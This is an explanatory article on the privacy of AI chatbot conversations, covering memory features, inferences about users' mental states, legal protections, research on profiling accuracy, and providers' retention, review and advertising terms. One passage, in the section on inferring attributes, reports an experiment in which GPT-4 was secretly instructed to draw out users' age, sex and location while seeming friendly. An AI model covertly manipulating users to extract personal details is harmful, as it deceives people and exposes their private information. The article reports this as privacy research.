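# Privacy of AI conversations and of what AI systems infer about their users' minds

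## What an AI assistant records about a user, and what protection means

An AI assistant is a program that responds in ordinary language to what a person types, says or uploads. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The model that writes the answers usually runs on the company's servers rather than the user's device, so the company receives whatever the user sends, including questions about a rash or a failing marriage. What the user sends is called a prompt, and the company's stored record of prompts and replies is called the conversation log.

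Privacy here concerns who may see and use a user's words and the inferences a model draws from them, meaning conclusions about the user that the user never stated. Inferences about mood, belief, personality or illness bear on what lawyers and ethicists call mental privacy, a person's control over others' access to their thoughts and feelings.

### Mara

Mara, a fictional user, has an ordinary consumer account with memory switched on. This feature stores facts or summaries about a user and feeds them into later conversations. Over six weeks she asks about waking at 4 a.m., a custody dispute and the side effects of a medicine. She never says she is depressed, but the assistant saves a note that she "may be depressed".

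She lives in California. If she lived in Germany, her words and the note would be the same, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data, would apply to her chats. The provider's terms might also differ. OpenAI, for example, has a separate *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and *US privacy policy* (2026).

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories that 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated for research. Some memory entries recorded a question about a passing symptom as a lasting description of the person, such as a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough". In an illustration modelled on this data, the visible reply contains nothing sensitive, but the memory stores the user's age, occupation and symptom.

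### The kinds of information

Much of what the provider holds is the text Mara typed. It also holds metadata, which is information about the exchange other than its content. The metadata OpenAI lists includes the internet address, browser, device, general location, and date and time of each request. If Mara writes when she wakes at night, the timestamps alone show which nights she slept badly.

Replies can reveal as much as prompts. An answer about side effects often names the condition the medicine treats, so someone who reads only the reply may learn something Mara left out of her question.

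Saved memory is kept separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a note saved from it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older design that keeps a list of short notes and a newer one that keeps updating a broader summary. The company announced the newer design in *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about building memory from many past conversations. Memory is much quicker to read than the full chat history, and Garimella observes in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that anyone wanting a fast impression of a person's life would choose it. He used a language model to label 12,112 memories from 766 users. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit, but 5.8% identified other people, including children, spouses and coworkers, who had no way of knowing they had been recorded. Mara's questions about custody could put her child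 and the other parent in the same position.

Users rarely ask for these notes. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, collected 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember" or "save". They found a request in only 4% of cases. Zaman and Hoque allowed for misspellings and several languages, and found just under 5%. Both searches would miss requests phrased differently, though hardly often enough to change the conclusion.

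OpenAI's statements are less clear about what the notes may contain. OpenAI says in one help page that ChatGPT is trained not to remember health details unless users ask it to, but warns in its current guide to memory that sensitive information can appear there if users share it. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants. Both audits examined the older list of notes, so they do not show how the newer summaries work.

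An inference can appear in any of these places. The assistant may write it into a reply ("it sounds as though you have been low") or into memory, as with Mara. A provider may also put one in a profile. For example, OpenAI estimates users' ages to give them an age-appropriate experience. In the same policy, the company says it does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". That promise covers only processing done for that purpose, so it is unclear how it applies to a note that a memory feature produces while personalizing an answer.

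Other inferences are never written down. A model can adjust its answer because a user seems unhappy without recording anything about her mood. But anyone who holds the log can still infer her mood from it. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, removed the messages in which users described themselves and had a freely downloadable model guess age, gender and country from the rest. The model did well above chance on country and gender. Deleting Mara's note would therefore remove one sentence but leave the chats from which it could be written again.

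### Why a prompt can reveal more than a search query

Someone using a search engine might enter "waking 4am" and, some days later, the name of a drug. The same person might tell an AI assistant when the waking began, whether that was before or after her first court hearing, what she has already tried, and what she is afraid a judge will make of it. The log then includes her motives and the order of events, which an observer would have to guess from a list of searches. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, made this point in the Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). He said that with the whole prompt and the back and forth, "there's no guessing at what your thought process is".

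Of 1.24 million messages that Zaman and Garimella classified by machine, 34.5% contained personal information. The third-largest category, at 11.6% of those messages, was mental state, personality and mood, while mental health as such made up 1.4%. Mara is typical in this respect, since users talk about how they feel much more often than they name an illness. *Bowling with ChatGPT*, a 2026 study of donated conversations, found personal data in more than 35% of exchanges where people treated the system as a companion, compared with 18 to 20% where they used it as an adviser or assistant.

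Chats are more revealing than other records about only some traits. Zaman and Garimella also had the Google and YouTube histories of 212 of their Indian participants and ran the same guessing exercise on each source. ChatGPT logs gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, while search histories did better on gender, religion and income. The case for treating prompts as especially revealing rests on the reasoning they contain, since they are not a better source of facts in general.

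### An inference is not a reading of thoughts

When a model records that Mara may be depressed, its only evidence about her mind is her words. She mentioned early waking, a custody fight and questions about medication, which tend to appear near talk of depression in the model's training text, and the note reflects that pattern. She may be depressed, but the medication may be waking her, or her sister may be the one taking it.

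Prompts don't always show what a user thinks, because people also type fiction, exaggerate, and ask on behalf of others. Some writing on the subject blurs this difference. In Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), a lawyer at the firm describes prompts as conversations with ourselves and warns that third parties can now know "exactly what we were thinking". The description has some merit, because people type to an assistant with less of an audience in mind than when they write an email, but the warning overstates what prompts reveal. Several product practitioners in *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026), a study of AI designed to respond to users' mental states, doubted that such systems would ever infer those states accurately. One noted that even humans cannot know another person's mind directly.

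Some memory entries follow the user's words more closely than others. Dash and colleagues had a second model compare entries with what users had written. It rated 77% as stated outright or closely paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, although some of the low ratings arose because it could not see files the user had uploaded. In one entry, a request for "bands like Nirvana" had become a note that the user likes Nirvana. Mara's note is therefore a less common kind than a saved job title. A mistaken note can still do harm, because someone who reads "may be depressed" cannot tell whether the guess was a good one.

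### Four parties

*AI complicates old Internet privacy risks*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that privacy experts see roughly the same risk as there has always been for data on a company's servers, which is that employees, government agencies, lawyers and criminals may get access to it. These are nearly all the parties a user might want protection from.

The provider already has the data. Its staff or contractors may read some conversations, and it may train models on users' conversations. OpenAI also personalizes advertising for users on its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings.

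The state means police, prosecutors and other authorities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, investigators have sought or used chatbot histories in cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism. In an account published in the Daily Herald, The Washington Post reported finding a dozen court cases in two years that cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, the transcripts came from a search of the user's own device rather than from the provider. In a handful of instances, the AI company had alerted the authorities.

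A litigation opponent is the other side in a civil suit. For Mara, this is the other parent, who has an interest in anything about her health.

Outsiders are everybody else, from a thief with the user's password to a relative who picks up her tablet. They can also be businesses. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes how an advertising tracker on a chatbot's website can receive both a visitor's identity and the context of the conversation, and link them. Someone who buys chat logs can be an outsider too. In November 2026, the *AI Weekly* notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, reported that the chat logs of 20 million users of the chatbot company Character.AI had entered a bankruptcy sale. EPIC's senior counsel described bankruptcy as a way for a company to shed its privacy obligations.

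### Five sources of protection

Whatever protection Mara has comes from one or more of five places, and each restrains some of these parties and leaves others alone.

| Source | What it consists of | Whom it mainly restrains | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The provider's terms and privacy policy, or a business customer's own agreement | The provider | It does not bind strangers to the agreement, and it normally yields to a court order |
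| Privacy statute | The GDPR; the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA); the US Stored Communications Act, on when a provider may or must disclose stored communications | Companies that hold the data and, in part, authorities that ask for it | Exceptions, including some for legal claims and official demands |
| Constitutional or human right | The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, against unreasonable searches and seizures; the European Convention on Human Rights | The state | The Fourth Amendment does not reach private companies or litigants acting on their own account |
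| Evidentiary privilege | Rules that keep certain confidential communications, such as those between client and lawyer, out of evidence | Prosecutors and opponents in court | The provider can still read the words, and a thief can still publish them |
| Technical design | Encryption, models that run on the user's device, systems that keep no record | Anyone who lacks the key or the record | Copies elsewhere, above all on the user's own phone |

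A contract of this kind permits some disclosures as well as forbidding others. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with authorities or other third parties if it determines, "in our sole discretion", that a user has broken its terms or the law.

Constitutional protection has been growing in the United States. The legal publisher Best Lawyers explains that in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that acquiring a user's location data from Google was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though the user had let Google collect it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that obtaining chat logs should require a warrant under the same long-standing principle that covers letters and emails.

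Privilege is less certain. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, could not use privilege to keep his exchanges with Claude from prosecutors. NAAG (2026), the association of US state attorneys general, reports that another federal court reached the opposite conclusion about AI-generated material that same month.

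Technical design offers the broadest protection. The Loeb & Loeb essay favors systems in which the provider cannot connect a prompt with a person, because nobody can disclose a record that does not exist. Even such a system would not have helped Heppner, since federal agents took the transcripts from his own devices and Anthropic handed over nothing.

### One set of chats, two parties

A teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, claiming that their apps had caused him years of addiction and mental health problems. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that he also confided in ChatGPT, at one point asking what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The companies' lawyers brought those conversations into the public record. One of his own lawyers later said the conversations did not affect how the case ended.

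The police would generally have needed a warrant or R.K.C.'s consent to search his phone, but the companies did not need a warrant. In a civil suit, each side must hand over relevant material during a stage called discovery, and a claim about a person's mental health can make his private remarks about his feelings relevant. R.K.C. also could not have held the four companies to OpenAI's privacy policy, because they were not parties to it. Mara's custody dispute could put her in a similar position. A constitutional rule would limit police searches of her phone, but the other parent's lawyer could ask for the same chats and for the note.

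## What a model can infer about a user's mind from text, and how well

In tests, language models are good at inferring a person's circumstances, such as their sex or where they live, but much weaker at inferring their personality or what they are thinking at a given moment. For depression, as in the note that Mara "may be depressed", the results range from poor to fairly good, and the main difference seems to be whether users had come to talk about their mood.

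### From words to an attribute

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers then adjust each list based on the text before it, producing numbers that researchers call activations. By the last layers, the activations at the end of Mara's message reflect the hour she mentioned and the court hearing a few lines earlier. The model uses these activations to assign a probability to every possible next token.

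A language model can profile its users without being programmed to do so. In training, it learned to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. A writer's age, region and mood affect which words they use, so learning these associations improved its predictions. The model uses the same associations when someone asks it how old a writer is, or when a memory feature instructs it to note useful facts about a user.

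A model can draw on the wording, the topic or a detail of context. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who complained about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that maneuver. Mental states seldom leave such a specific clue. Early waking can be a sign of depression, but it can also result from small children, shift work, some medicines or worry about an upcoming hearing, so a model has to combine several weak clues.

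Developers can also ask a model for guesses outright. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to list as many attributes of a user as possible, each with a reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The lowest scores are for guesses that are "very speculative but plausible". The model generates the scores itself, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that six in ten such guesses are right. Mara's note has neither a score nor a reason. The prompt also favors stable, general traits over one-time statements, which could lead a model to record six bad weeks as a lasting trait.

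Evidence builds up because the chat system normally sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so the model reads Mara's twentieth message in light of the first nineteen. Each clue shifts the odds, and the effects would multiply if the clues were independent. Mara's are not, because someone who wakes at 4 a.m. will probably also mention being tired and unable to concentrate. Three such messages may contain little more evidence than one.

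Memory carries a guess about a user into new conversations. The system adds saved notes to the text the model reads before answering, so the model sees the note that Mara "may be depressed" without the messages it was based on. If she then writes that she can't face the hearing, the model is more likely to treat this as a symptom, and a later summary could drop the "may". Zaman and Hoque audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found personal health information in 21% of them. They report that memory disproportionately kept the diagnostic, higher-risk details.

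A chatbot can also ask questions designed to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hidden instruction to find out a user's age, sex and place of residence while appearing to make friendly conversation. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users and were told not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, the questioner's first guess was right 59% of the time. The experiment shows that such a chatbot is easy to build, but it is weaker evidence of how guarded real people would be, because the users were simulated.

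### Reading the model's own estimate of its user

A model can form an estimate of its user without stating it in its output, and researchers look for such estimates with a method called probing. They run many conversations through the model, using conversations for which they already have a label for the user, such as "over 65". They record the model's activations at one layer and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from them. The probe is usually just a weighted sum of the activations. If it predicts well on conversations it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

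In the best-known example, from 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They displayed the estimates on a dashboard beside the chat and let users change them. The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time, which seemed to show that the model held detailed information about the user.

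Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reran the test without the language model. He trained a simple classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, and it did almost exactly as well as the probe, with 98% accuracy on age (the same as the probe) and 92% on gender (the probe had 94%). The classifier did so well because the "users" were GPT-3.5 and Llama playing people with an assigned age or education, and their messages revealed these traits. When Garg trained the classifier on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on the Llama ones, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned one model's style. He adds that the language model may still have an internal representation of its user, but that these accuracies cannot show that it does.

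Later work has moved to real chats. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They then trained probes to recover the model's own answers. For comparison, they trained other probes the older way, on prompts in which the user states the attribute. In tests on Llama 3.1, the older kind scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversation, where probes trained on natural conversation scored 0.70.

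Holmov and colleagues could also change Llama's estimate of the user. When they inserted an altered estimate into the model's activations, its answers about the user changed in 78% of attempts, compared with 21% for an older method. In one example, lowering the inferred income made the model's travel suggestions cheaper. The estimate may still be wrong, because these probes measure what the model represents about the user, and nobody checked that against the users themselves.

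It is unclear how easily a user can correct such an estimate. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that topics stereotypically linked to a group affected inferences about the user, and that for some groups this effect persisted even after the user said they belonged to a different group. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small personal project on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, found that the inferred age changed immediately when the user announced a change, and within one or two turns when they didn't. If Mara explained that the medicine was her sister's, the model might or might not drop its estimate.

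Probes give one label at a time, but newer tools are more flexible. *LatentQA* trains a second language model to answer open questions about a model's activations, using ordinary sentences. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) extends this idea and reports that its decoder identifies user attributes accurately and does better than asking the model directly. Only the provider or someone running an open model can use these methods, because they all need access to the activations. The other parent's lawyer could not probe Mara's assistant, but could paste her transcript into another assistant and ask what the transcript suggests about her health.

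### Tests on what real people wrote

Staab and colleagues' main experiment used 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. The researchers read the comments, using a search engine to help, and labeled eight attributes where they could, including age, income, relationship status and place of birth. None of the eight was a mental state. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labelers and 240 times faster. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were true, so the score measures how closely GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers.

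Results for personality are much weaker. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) used 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences and then answered a standard ten-question personality test. The best correlation between a model's scores and people's own answers was 0.27, so its scores accounted for about 7% of the variation between people. The models gave nearly the same scores when the researchers ran them again, so consistent scores are not evidence of an accurate profile. The models also tended to give moderate-to-high scores on every trait. Later models may do better, but the interviews gave these models more information than most chats would.

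It is also hard to infer what a user is thinking during a chat. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) collected 10,174 thoughts that 1,058 users wrote down while chatting with AI assistants, with 20 different models used in total. The thoughts differed in meaning from the messages, and leading models had difficulty inferring them from the conversation. This is the most direct evidence against treating a chat log as a transcript of someone's mind, because the researchers had both the messages and the thoughts users recorded.

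Two studies from 2026 examined depression, and both labelled participants using the PHQ, a short questionnaire on how often a person has had symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness in the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers the ordinary ChatGPT histories of 766 people in the US, UK and Canada, of whom 195 scored 10 or more. As a group, these 195 held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the rest, and they used "I" and "me" more.

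These differences were of little use for classifying individuals. Given one person from each group, the best classifier ranked the higher scorer first about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the people it flagged, 34% belonged to the higher-scoring group, and it identified just under half of that group. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that the classifier was too weak to justify silently screening people's private histories. But their classifiers relied on single words, word categories and topics, and a large model trained for the task might extract more.

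In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how depressed users were from their conversations with Ash, a mental health app made by the researchers' employer, Slingshot AI. They had the first week of conversation from 3,953 users who had already filled in a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. On 422 users the model had not seen, it ranked a higher scorer above a lower scorer 88% of the time, and its estimates were off by about 4 points on average.

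Part of the gap between 59% and 88% probably comes from the stronger model, but the text was also very different. People open a mental health app to describe their mood, sleep and worries, while a ChatGPT history is mostly emails, homework and code. Mara's history is somewhere in between, because she has a general account but has used it for six weeks to talk about sleep, medicine and a family conflict.

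The Ash model was also poor at recognizing people with minimal symptoms. Of 29 such test users, it put one in the right band, 18 in the band above, and the rest higher still. It had few people with low scores to learn from, since 82% of the sample scored 10 or more. Some of the questionnaire scores may also have been wrong. A second model reviewed the transcripts and found that they directly contradicted the reported score in 10% of all cases and in a third of cases with minimal scores.

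Neither study had diagnoses from clinicians, so a correct prediction shows only how a person would answer the questionnaire, not whether they have a depressive illness. Mara could score several points for poor sleep and tiredness that her medicine caused. The studies also provide little evidence about suicidal thinking. Sehgal and colleagues used the eight-question version, which omits the question about it, and Tieleman and colleagues predicted only the total of nine answers, which can be high in someone without such thoughts.

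### A test on simulated mental health chats

Because real mental health conversations are sensitive, some researchers simulate them. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, drew 240 profiles from a US government health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. A Claude model played each person and was instructed to treat personal details as private by default. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT-5.4 then tried to infer 21 attributes from the transcript, with up to three ranked guesses for each.

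On average, the model found enough evidence to guess nine of the 21 attributes, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. In the worst case, it correctly inferred 15 attributes of a 43-year-old married health practitioner with a child, including her anxiety disorder, her depression and the fact that she had left counseling. If a correct answer in any of the model's three guesses counts as a success, 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes, and 45% exposed all six.

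Some of these figures overstate the model's ability. One of the six attributes is a distress level with only three possible values, so three guesses were bound to include the right one. On its first guess, the model was right 65% of the time about distress level, 51% about how often the person felt depressed, and 95% about existing mental health conditions, although a simulated patient may simply have mentioned those conditions.

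Wang and colleagues compared the simulated chats with real counseling transcripts by running the same inference on both. Speakers disclosed almost the same number of attributes in each, about nine per conversation, but the mix was different. The model found evidence of how depressed the speaker was in 86% of the simulated chats and 27% of the real sessions. For mental health conditions, the figures were 98% and 58%. Real speakers more often gave away their age, sex and education, presumably in passing. The simulation therefore probably overstates how much a chat reveals about mental health and understates how much it reveals about these demographic details. Nobody could check the model's guesses about the real speakers, because the transcripts came without profiles.

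The simulated patients' emotions were also much steadier than those of the real patients, whose mood rose and fell from one turn to the next. A model that detects emotion well in simulated text may do worse with a person whose feelings change during the conversation.

Longer conversations revealed more, but length accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the simulated chats and 6% in the real ones. Mara's first long message about her sleep may have revealed much of what her messages over the next six weeks did.

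### Inference already in use

Providers already run classifiers that detect distress by scoring a message or a whole conversation. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can show a crisis line, switch to a more cautious model or send the conversation to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are not.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company reported 800 million weekly users that month, so the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people. Both estimates describe what appears in the text, so they leave out people who hide their intentions and may include some who are writing fiction.

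Age prediction sorts users into adults and minors. OpenAI said in January 2026 that its system combines a user's stated age with how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. Much of this is metadata, so users can provide evidence of their age without mentioning it. An adult misclassified as a minor can correct the mistake with a selfie, but this gives the verification service more personal information. Judging whether someone is under 18 is easier than guessing their exact age, but many of the mistakes will involve people aged 17 to 20, for whom the result matters most.

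### How often a flag is right

The chance that a detector's flag is right depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 users are depressed, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 64 of the 80 users who are depressed and 92 of the 920 who are not, so 41% of the 156 flagged users are depressed.

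The odds give the same result. Before the flag, the odds that a user is depressed are 80 to 920. A depressed user is eight times as likely to be flagged as another user (80% versus 10%), so a flag raises the odds to 640 to 920, or 64 to 92. The probability of depression therefore rises from 8% to 41%. For an unflagged user, it is about 2%.

The table shows the same calculation for the two depression studies. It applies each detector's error rates to 1,000 users, 80 of whom are depressed, with depression defined as a questionnaire score of 10 or more. The last column is approximate because the error rates would probably shift somewhat in a new group of users.

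| Detector | Share of cases caught | Share of others wrongly flagged | A flag is right, in the study's own sample | A flag is right, if 8% are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 10% | – | 41% |
| Tieleman and colleagues (mental health app) | 92% | 36% | 91% | 18% |
| Sehgal and colleagues (ordinary ChatGPT histories) | 49% | about 32% | 34% | about 12% |

The app's detector was right about 91% of the test users it flagged, but about 80% of all the test users scored above the threshold. Tieleman and colleagues point out that a program that flagged everyone in the test would have been right 80% of the time. Far fewer people in the general public score that high, so a company that advertised the 91% figure and then used the detector on the public would be right about only 18% of the people it flagged.

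The effect is stronger for rare conditions. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users show real suicidal intent, in line with OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. A detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would find 120 people and flag about 1,000 more by mistake, so roughly one flag in nine would be right. That may be acceptable when a flag only triggers a message with a helpline number, but it is much harder to defend if the provider calls the police.

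Mara's note is like a flag from a detector whose error rates are unknown. If those rates were similar to the ones in the worked example, and nothing else set Mara apart from other users, the note would probably be wrong. But a parent in a custody dispute may be more likely than most people to be depressed. If 20% of such parents were depressed, a flag from the same detector would be right 67% of the time. The note's wording, "may be depressed", is consistent with both results, and would also be consistent with a 12% chance that she is depressed.

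## How providers store, review and use conversations

If a safety system flags one of Mara's chats, even by mistake, that can change how long the provider keeps the chat and who reads it. Mara can control other things through her settings, such as whether the provider may train models on her chats. Most of these settings have exceptions, which companies often explain on a different page.

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), the law professor Theodore Christakis compared the privacy policies, help pages and on-screen notices of five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. He collected these texts between February 1 and 23, 2026. Where they were vague or inconsistent, he reported that instead of guessing what the company meant. He did not inspect the companies' systems, so the study shows what the companies' terms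 allow them to do with chats but not how often they do it. He found little sign of abuse, but much that an ordinary user could not work out.

### Sending and storing a chat

When Mara presses send, her app encrypts the message and sends it to the provider, whose servers decrypt it because the model needs the text to answer. This encryption protects her from someone spying on a café's wifi but not from the provider, and she has no setting that changes this. OpenAI also shares content with outside companies that help run its services, and sends them selected portions for labeling and safety work.

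ChatGPT keeps an ordinary chat, archived or not, until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, creates no memories and is not used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A temporary chat can also draw on existing memories if the user chooses a personalized version. If Mara had asked about her medicine in a temporary chat, the assistant would have saved no note, but the company could still have kept a copy of the chat for up to 30 days.

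Legal duties override all of these retention periods. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted.

### Automated scanning and human review

Providers use software to check conversations for signs of misuse. Christakis reports that Anthropic uses specially trained versions of Claude to check chats as they happen, and a second system that condenses many exchanges into a summary of the account. The summaries help Anthropic spot activity that no single message would reveal, such as an organized influence campaign. Opting out of training does not stop safety checks, and Anthropic may still use conversations its software flags to train its safety systems.

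Companies may also keep a chat for longer if it is flagged. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company keeps chats that its systems flag as breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the classifier scores for up to seven. OpenAI reserves the right to keep content it has banned, but gives no fixed period. False alarms are common, so some of the chats that companies keep for these reasons will be harmless. In serious cases, a company may also report a user to the police.

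OpenAI also allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read some chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support and fix problems, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these purposes. OpenAI logs each access, but Christakis found that users of the services he studied typically cannot find out whether anyone has selected a particular chat for review.

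Google and Anthropic separate a chat from the user's account before a reviewer sees it. This protects the user less when the chat itself contains identifying details. If Mara has mentioned her job, her child's name and the date of a hearing, a reviewer who knows the family could recognize her without seeing her account.

Google tells Gemini users not to enter confidential information or anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Christakis praises this warning for being direct, and OpenAI now has a similar one on a help page. But he also cites a task force of European data protection authorities, which said companies may not shift their legal responsibilities to users by making them answerable for what they type. The advice is also hard to follow. Mara, for example, would have to leave out the medicine, the custody dispute and the sleeplessness, which are her reasons for using the assistant.

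### Training and the feedback button

ChatGPT users can stop OpenAI from training on new chats by turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, and they keep their chat history and all features. In Gemini, turning off the "Keep Activity" setting to avoid training also stops Google from saving new chats to the user's history, though Google still stores them for up to 72 hours. A Gemini user who wants to return to a long conversation about her health therefore has a reason to leave training on.

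Christakis found that at OpenAI and xAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. If Mara opted out and then clicked thumbs-down on one bad answer about side effects, the company could train on everything she had written in that chat about the custody dispute. He recommends that feedback never override an opt-out or, failing that, that the company warn the user first.

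Anthropic made the biggest recent change to training terms. Until September 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if users had submitted feedback. Its new privacy policy took effect on September 28 (Anthropic, 2025), and it gave existing users until October 8 to accept the new terms and choose whether to allow training (Anthropic, 2025). The company describes users as choosing to allow training, but Christakis classifies training as on by default because the setting was already on when users reached the screen asking them to accept the terms.

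If a user allows training, Anthropic may also keep de-identified copies of her chats in its training systems for up to five years. If she later withdraws permission, Anthropic will not use her old or new chats in future training, but it does not remove the old ones from training runs in progress or from models it has already trained.

A model might repeat something it learned from a user's chats, although the evidence comes mostly from other kinds of text. Christakis cites an experiment in which Stanford and Yale researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel by prompting it to continue passages. Extracting Mara's chats would be much harder because an attacker would have no passage of hers to start from. Google's tests of its Gemini 2 models found no personal information in the memorized text they detected. The longer storage and additional readers that come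 with training are probably a greater risk to Mara than a model repeating her chats to a stranger.

### Memory and advertising

Memory has a separate setting from training. In ChatGPT, the training control is under "Data controls" and the memory control is under "Personalization", so Mara could opt out of training and ChatGPT could still save notes about her mood.

Memory can also influence advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, and has been extending them to other regions. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, labeled ads appear below answers on the Free and Go plans. When personalization is on, the system can use past chats and memories to choose an ad. Christakis found that personalization was on by default in the US test. Mara can turn it off, but she will still see ads related to her current chat. To avoid ads entirely, she must pay for a higher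 plan or accept a free version with fewer messages and features.

In Europe, OpenAI shows personalized ads only to users who consent. Those who refuse may still see generic ads based on the current chat, their location and the time of day.

OpenAI also promises not to show ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. This limits where ads appear, but it does not rule out a chat about waking at 4 a.m. influencing an ad Mara sees the next day beside a recipe. The company says advertisers never see chats or memories and receive only totals, such as views and clicks. But The Keyword reports that OpenAI disclosed in its US policy of April 30, 2026 that it shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners, and that marketing cookies are on by default for free users.

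In October 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use conversations with Meta AI to select posts and ads on services such as Facebook and Instagram. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or political views to show people ads, but it did not let users opt out of the change as a whole.

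Promises about advertising may not last. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and ads a "last resort", less than two years before OpenAI introduced them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads, and that it would explain its reasons if it reconsidered.

### Seven providers compared

All the providers below train on at least some consumer chats. A 2025 Stanford study by Jennifer King and colleagues, which Christakis cites, found that six US developers, including Meta and Microsoft, did so by default. The entries for Google, xAI and DeepSeek come from Christakis's study.

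| Provider and date of terms | Trains on consumer chats by default | Storage | Human review | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT), late 2026 | Yes | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes | On Free and Go plans; may use past chats and memory |
| Anthropic (Claude), late 2026 | Yes | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years in training systems if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged | Yes | None |
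| Google (Gemini), February 2026 | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Up to 72 hours with that setting off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Yes | None in Gemini; Google says it does not use these chats for ads |
| Meta (Meta AI), December 2025 | Yes | No single fixed period | Yes | Uses chats to choose ads on its other services in most countries |
| Microsoft (Copilot), 2025 | Yes | 18 months by default | Yes, for some chats | Yes |
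| xAI (Grok), February 2026 | Yes | About 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | Yes | None disclosed inside Grok |
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | Policy permits training; default unclear | No clear period for reviewed chats | Yes | None disclosed |

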